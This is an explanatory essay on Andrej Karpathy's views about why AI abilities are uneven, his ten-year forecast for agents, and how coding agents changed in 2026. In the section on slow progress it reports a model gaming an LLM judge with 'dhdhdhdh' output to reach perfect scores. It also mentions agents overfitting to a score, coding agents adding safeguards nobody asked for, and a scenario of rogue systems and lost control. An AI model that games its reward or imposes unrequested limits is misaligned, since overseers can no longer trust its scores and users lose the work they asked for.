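The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a closely related argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He expects that AI will soon solve every solvable problem whose answers are easy enough to check. He adds that a model normally has to do well on problems it hasn't seen, but that with an important unsolved problem, such as one in science, a single success is enough, even if the method works nowhere else.

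### What the labs choose to train

By April 2026 Karpathy thought verifiability was only half of the explanation. In a conversation transcribed in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he attributes jaggedness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Many tasks are easy to check, but labs build exercises mainly for those that make money, such as coding.

In his chess example, OpenAI's GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributed this to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI had decided to add to pretraining, though some people took it as a sign of growing general intelligence. Chess was equally easy to score for both models, so in his view ease of scoring didn't explain the difference. Users are therefore "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing", in words that Dubach quotes. The models come with no manual, so users have to find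 the gaps themselves.

He also used the question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They have to drive, since the car must be there, but he said that even state-of-the-art models might advise walking. This example is weak evidence. Earlier the same month, Karpathy had mentioned ChatGPT's voice mode failing the question, and Willison pointed out that this mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. That failure may show only that the model was old.

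The post with the transcript also contains a "rough formula" written by an LLM: capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value. Karpathy had given the model the transcript and his recent writing and asked for a summary, which he labelled as AI-generated and said read "ok without glaring mistakes". The formula doesn't appear in the transcript, but people have started to attribute it to him. For example, dsebastien's *AI Verifiability as a Capability Ceiling* says he made it explicit at the event.

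Nobody has measured any of the formula's four terms, and multiplying them makes little sense. Economic value matters mainly because it attracts training attention, so the formula counts it twice. Chess has little economic value, so under the formula GPT-4 should have improved only slightly at it. The simpler explanation, that models do well at tasks that are "verifiable" and that "labs care" about, is better, though vaguer.

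### Testing the explanation

Karpathy wrote that models might surpass top experts at checkable tasks such as mathematics, and results in mathematics over the following year fit his explanation. *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that an internal OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 research problems and that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the work in October. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

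The other half of the claim, that tasks without a clear score lag behind, is harder to test, because progress on a task like essay writing is hard to measure for the same reason that essays are hard to score in training. Benchmarks can't settle the question either. Karpathy stopped trusting them in 2025 because a benchmark is itself a checkable task, so labs can train on close imitations of it and raise the score without improving the model much at other tasks.

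How often a model guesses could be a better test of the "labs care" explanation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this the hallucination rate.

Guessing is easy to score, so verifiability alone would not explain a wide gap between two otherwise similar models, but the choice of reward might. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model loses nothing by guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing beats not answering only when *p* is above one half. Labs that chose different rewards would get models with different habits, and hallucination would then be less of a fixed trait of models trained on human text than the June 2025 talk implied. Labs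 don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to check this.

Karpathy's idea that models do well at what labs care about can explain almost any result afterwards, because he can say that a lab trained for whatever its model does well and neglected the rest. Simplifying microGPT was at least partly checkable, since a program can count lines and test whether the code still runs, so he has to explain the models' failure there by saying that labs neglected the task. He also says that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, which makes his account even harder to disprove.

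A fair test would need a prediction made in advance. A lab could train two copies of one model, give only one of them extra practice on mathematics and code, and ask readers who don't know which is which to compare their essays and advice. If the extra practice improved the writing about as much as the mathematics, that would count against Karpathy's explanation. So would a case where a lab spent heavily on training its model for a checkable task that was cheap to run and within the model's reach, but the model didn't improve.

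### Why people disagree about AI

Karpathy has used the same explanation for arguments about AI. On 10 April 2026 he wrote that two groups were talking past each other. One had tried a free version of ChatGPT, perhaps the year before, and laughed at its mistakes. The other paid for the newest agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, where progress had been "nothing short of staggering". Even the best models had improved much less at search, writing and advice, so paying for them was not enough to move someone from the first group to the second.

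He returned to the subject in October, when he divided people into four groups by their use of LLMs, according to InternetUA's *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026). About 6 billion people have hardly used an LLM, and 1 to 2 billion sometimes use a free one. About 20 million do complex technical work with frontier models. Only about 5,000 can use the labs' strongest internal systems, where, he said, thousands of agents may work together for weeks.

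In *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂，全世界只有5000人知道它有多恐怖*, 华尔街见闻 lists three causes he gave for the gap: small questions don't reveal what a model can do, abilities are uneven, and people have access to different systems.

All four numbers are Karpathy's guesses. The figure for occasional users is plausible. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft estimated that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, which is roughly a billion people. The 20 million is harder to check because counts of paying customers don't show who is doing complex work. There is no outside figure for the 5,000. Karpathy has worked at Anthropic since May and may know more than he can say, but readers can't verify that.

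On Karpathy's account, many people lower in the ranking are right about how useful the models are for their own work. A manager who spends the day talking to people may try the best model available and find it little use. Karpathy wrote in October that he understood why non-technical friends felt that way. Such a manager would be wrong only if they concluded that programmers must be exaggerating.

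Unequal access is a separate problem, because the public can't judge a model it can't use, however much practice it has. To narrow this gap, Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed on 2 December that labs be barred from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days.

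## The ten-year forecast for agents and his later posts

Karpathy expected capable agents to take about ten years, partly because of the gaps in what models could do. He gave that forecast in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel released on 17 October 2025 as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The YouTube version, *“We’re summoning ghosts, not building animals”*, has had about 1.2 million views. By the end of that December, Karpathy had almost entirely stopped writing code by hand.

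Patel began by asking Karpathy why he spoke of the "decade of agents". Karpathy said he was reacting to people who had called 2025 the year of agents. He used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex every day and found them extremely impressive. But he was thinking of something closer to "an employee or an intern that you would hire to work with you", and the agents of the time couldn't fill that role.

He named four shortcomings of agents. They weren't intelligent enough. They weren't multimodal enough, meaning they were much weaker with images, sound and video than with text. They couldn't do computer use, which is operating ordinary software with a screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. And they had no continual learning, so a user couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it. He said it would take about a decade to work through all of these problems.

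Patel asked Karpathy why he had settled on ten years and not one or fifty. His estimate was intuitive, based on some 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI and his sense that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. Averaging that out, he said, "it just feels like a decade to me". He had also tried to build agents too early. At OpenAI he worked on one that navigated web pages by clicking and typing, but it received a reward so rarely that it learned almost nothing. It needed to be built on a language model, which wasn't available yet.

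### From interns to AGI

Patel's title had already applied the forecast to artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of agents. In the interview, Karpathy defined AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, a much higher standard than doing an intern's work.

Fortune ran two articles within days. The headline of *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) said agents would take a decade "before they even work", although Karpathy was using them daily. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) treated the forecast as one about AGI and quoted Karpathy calling the industry's output "slop". He had said that while discussing agents' code, and a moment later he called the models amazing. Willison (2025) was more careful in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noting that Karpathy defined "agent" more strictly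 than Willison did. Willison wrote that agents that could replace an employee were not coming in 2025, but that good coding agents had already arrived.

Karpathy wrote in a long clarification on X that his timelines were "5-10X pessimistic" compared with what people heard at AI parties in San Francisco, but optimistic compared with those of a growing number of sceptics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the party guests must therefore expect AGI in one or two years. Karpathy also wrote that ten years should count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI". This corrected the headlines' gloom but accepted their framing of his forecast as one about AGI, so he is partly responsible for the confusion between intern-like agents and AGI. The AI safety researcher Rob Miles, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found it strange that AGI in a decade was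 now considered the "anti hype" position.

### Why he expected slow progress

Karpathy thought reinforcement learning, the main training method, was crude. It makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including any wrong turns. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work produces a single number, which training then applies to the whole attempt. A person would review the attempt and work out which parts had helped.

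The noise does less damage than this suggests. If a useless step turns up as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, training discourages it about as much as it encourages it, and the effects eventually cancel out. But this takes a great many attempts, which require a lot of compute when an agent has to work for hours before it gets a score.

Scoring each step separately would help, but it requires judging unfinished work. Labs have tried using another LLM as the judge. Karpathy described a case in which the scores suddenly became perfect because the model had learned to trail off into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge had not been trained on such text. Developers can train a judge to reject that string, but the model will probably find another that scores well. He thought LLM training still needed three to five major new ideas.

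Much of his caution came from his years at Tesla. Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986, and around 2014 a friend at what is now Waymo took Karpathy on a faultless drive around Palo Alto. He thought self-driving cars were nearly ready. In 2025 he still considered the technology unfinished, because there were few cars, they cost too much to run and people in remote centres were helping them.

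He called the work between demo and product a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has its first nine. Each additional nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

An agent needs more nines of reliability than a single action does, because its tasks have many steps. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds or fails independently, an agent that gets 90% of steps right will finish about 12% of such tasks (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step it finishes about 82%, and at 99.9% about 98%. With 200 steps, an agent at 99.9% per step finishes only about 82% of tasks, so a task ten times as long needs roughly one more nine per step for the same success rate.

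In real work, a failed step doesn't always ruin the task, because an agent that runs tests may notice the failure and try again. The errors that ruin it are the ones the agent misses. Agents can therefore improve faster in programming, where tests catch many mistakes, than the arithmetic alone implies.

Patel doubted that self-driving was a good guide to agents. Much of that decade had gone into teaching cars to recognise what was around them, and LLMs already have a good deal of common sense. Another copy of a model also costs far less than another car. Karpathy thought LLMs still had too many gaps for the first point to hold, but he agreed with the second, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical. He added that software mistakes can be as serious as a crash, for example if one exposes the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

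His most recent evidence was nanochat, the small ChatGPT-style system he had released that week. He spent just over a month on it and wrote nearly all of it himself, with a model autocompleting lines as he typed. Agents were no help on balance. He had written his own routine to combine the results from eight graphics chips at every step of training, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component programmers usually use. They also used outdated commands and added safeguards he didn't want.

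Agents were useful to Karpathy for a routine report and for rewriting one part in Rust, a programming language he was still learning. For the rewrite, he had a working Python version and tests to compare the new code against.

Patel remarked that many forecasts of very rapid progress depend on AI doing AI research, which was the kind of work the agents had just failed at. Karpathy agreed that this was one reason for his longer timeline, and said the models were weak at "code that has never been written before". Nanochat was good evidence of what agents could do in autumn 2025, but it could not show how fast they would improve.

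### Growth and control

Karpathy also expected the economy to keep growing at about 2% a year after AGI arrived. He had looked for any sign of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and couldn't find it, because new technology spreads so slowly that its effects merge into the existing curve. He thought AI would also spread gradually, doing some jobs and failing at others.

Patel replied that AGI would be labour itself, the equivalent of billions of extra people who could start companies and invent things. He said that growth had sped up before, from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution, and that no single invention was responsible. Hong Kong and Shenzhen, he added, had grown by more than 10% a year for decades. Karpathy objected that Patel was assuming a sudden jump, but said he was willing to be convinced.

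Mowshowitz thought the position contradicted itself. In the same conversation, Karpathy had said that an intelligence explosion had been under way for decades and that the curve would become "extremely vertical", which is hard to reconcile with a steady 2%. Mowshowitz also rejected Karpathy's guess that pure knowledge work makes up 10% to 20% of the economy and put the share nearer 75%. But the two numbers measure different things. Karpathy counted jobs that people can do entirely from home, while Mowshowitz included the desk work in mixed jobs and gave it extra weight because it pays better.

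Patel has the stronger argument if AGI means what Karpathy says it means. An iPhone needs people to operate it, but a system that can do any economically valuable task would not. Karpathy's stronger point is that such a system will arrive piece by piece, in which case growth might rise too gradually for anyone to notice a break in the trend.

He was less reassuring about control, and said that people would most likely build AI into everything while fewer and fewer of them understood it, and gradually lose control of it. He imagined many increasingly autonomous systems competing, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. Patel pointed out that losing understanding need not mean losing control, since a US president has far more power than understanding. Karpathy accepted this but still expected people to lose both. Individuals might direct their own agents while society as a whole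 lost control of the results.

Mowshowitz found this scenario believable and complained that Karpathy offered no way to prevent it. He added that a slower schedule gives people time to prepare but does not make the outcome safe.

### What changed after December

On 26 December 2025, ten weeks after the interview, Karpathy posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. *The guy who coined 'vibe coding'* quotes him as writing that he could be "10X more powerful" if he properly combined the tools that had appeared over the past year. Although he had blamed the agents in October, he now wrote that failing to combine these tools felt like a "skill issue", slang for a problem caused by the player rather than the game.

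In February 2026 he went further, writing that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", with some exceptions that he didn't specify. He credited better quality and the ability to stay coherent and keep going through long tasks. He was describing his own experience, and others had noticed the change earlier, including Willison, who dates it to November.

On the podcast No Priors in March, he said he probably hadn't typed a line of code since December. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80%, and that the agents' share had kept growing. No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents autoresearch and the loopy era of AI* records that he gave separate features to several agents at once and checked the results as carefully as the code warranted.

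That month he also released autoresearch, which runs on a simplified version of nanochat, the project that agents had been unable to help with in October. Karpathy (2026) describes the loop in the project's introduction. A person writes instructions in a text file, and the agent then repeats four steps:

1. It changes the training code.
2. It trains a small model for five minutes.
3. It checks whether the model has improved.
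4. It keeps the change if so and discards it if not.

The agent can run nearly 100 five-minute experiments in eight hours. Karpathy, who had two decades of experience, had already tuned the code by hand and didn't expect the agent to find much. Overnight, it found that he had not applied weight decay, which stops weights from growing too large, to one group of weights. It also found better settings for the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the weights.

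Willison reports that Shopify's variant, which made Liquid 53% faster in about 120 experiments, also cut its memory allocations by 61%. One change prepared the text form of every whole number from 0 to 999 in advance, which saved 267 allocations each time Liquid built a page.

In both cases the agent was improving finished code against a clear score. Karpathy said on No Priors that the method can't work without such a score, and that an agent left alone with one will tend to overfit to it. He still got frustrated with agents all the time. Using them felt like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a 10-year-old at once, and if he tried to go too far ahead, the whole thing became "net not useful", almost the same words he had used about agents and nanochat.

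In June, after joining Anthropic, he wrote that with its new model, Claude Fable 5, working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". He said he wanted more software as a result, including dashboards, single-use apps and much larger sets of tests. Because he was praising his employer's product, this post is weaker evidence than the February one, which he wrote as an outsider.

### A "latest" talk from 2023

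Karpathy does not appear to have repeated or withdrawn the ten-year figure since October 2025, although a July 2026 Wallstreetcn article, *Karpathy最新Agent观点*, seemed to show him repeating it. It presented as his "latest" view the idea that agents, like self-driving cars, are easy to demonstrate but take ten years to turn into a product.

The talk is three years older. The same outlet, Wallstreetcn, had covered it on 5 July 2023 in *OpenAI Co-founder* (2023), with the same advice to look to neuroscience and the same claim that the big labs had no lead in agents. Video Highlight's *Andrej Karpathy on Why you should work on AI AGENTS!* summarises a recording that also matches, including the comparison with self-driving cars and virtual reality.

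The ten-year wording appears only in the 2026 article, so it may be a loose paraphrase. If it is accurate, Karpathy was already predicting in 2023 that agents would take a decade, which would move his forecast date from about 2035 to 2033. It would also suggest that the figure was a rule of thumb about demos and products and had little to do with the state of agents in October 2025.

### The four missing parts in late 2026

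Computer use has changed a great deal. By March 2026, Ma reports, people were letting OpenClaw browse the web, shop, read files and send emails. In January, Karpathy had asked his own agent to find the Sonos speakers in his house. It scanned the home network, found that they had no password, looked up how to control them and played music in the study. It later ran the lights, heating and pool, and replaced six apps. Much of this used direct connections between programs rather than the screen and mouse. He also refused to give the agent access to his email and calendar, which an assistant would normally need, mainly because of security and privacy.

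The evidence on multimodality is more limited. The same household agent used a separate vision model to watch a camera and messaged Karpathy when a delivery truck arrived. That is useful, but such a narrow task doesn't show that one agent can handle images and sound as well as it handles text.

Whether agents are intelligent enough depends on the work. In October, Karpathy had asked Patel when he would prefer an agent to an employee. Within months, Karpathy preferred agents for his own programming, so for that kind of work the change came much sooner than he had forecast.

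In autoresearch, though, the agent mostly adjusted settings that researchers already knew about rather than inventing new methods. Karpathy said on No Priors that when he asked an agent to write the simplest possible language model, it couldn't come up with anything like his own 200-line microGPT, although it understood the finished code. That resembles his October complaint about code nobody has written before. But it was one informal trial, and he described it in March, before newer models such as Claude Fable 5 came out.

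Continual learning has progressed least. Karpathy compares it to sleep, which he thinks moves some of a day's experience into the brain's long-term wiring. LLMs have no such stage, and he said in October that they can't simply train on their own notes, because what they write varies too little. For example, ChatGPT produced only about three different jokes. In March he said on No Priors that models still told the joke about scientists not trusting atoms because they make everything up. He also said researchers had not yet worked out how to adjust a model's weights without harming its other abilities.

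Agents get around this by keeping notes and rereading them. Mowshowitz thinks better notes and longer context windows could solve much of the problem. He may be right in the case of an intern who has to learn one company's habits, but notes and longer context are less likely to help with skills that people learn through practice and can't easily write down.

As a forecast of AGI, Karpathy's decade was late by the standards of his industry. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected at the time that AI would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030, and that Musk had predicted AGI in 2025 or 2026. Mowshowitz put the expectations of the people he followed at four to ten years, which made 2035 the far end of their range. These other predictions are all for something much more capable than an intern, so they can't show whether ten years was too long for an intern-level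 agent.
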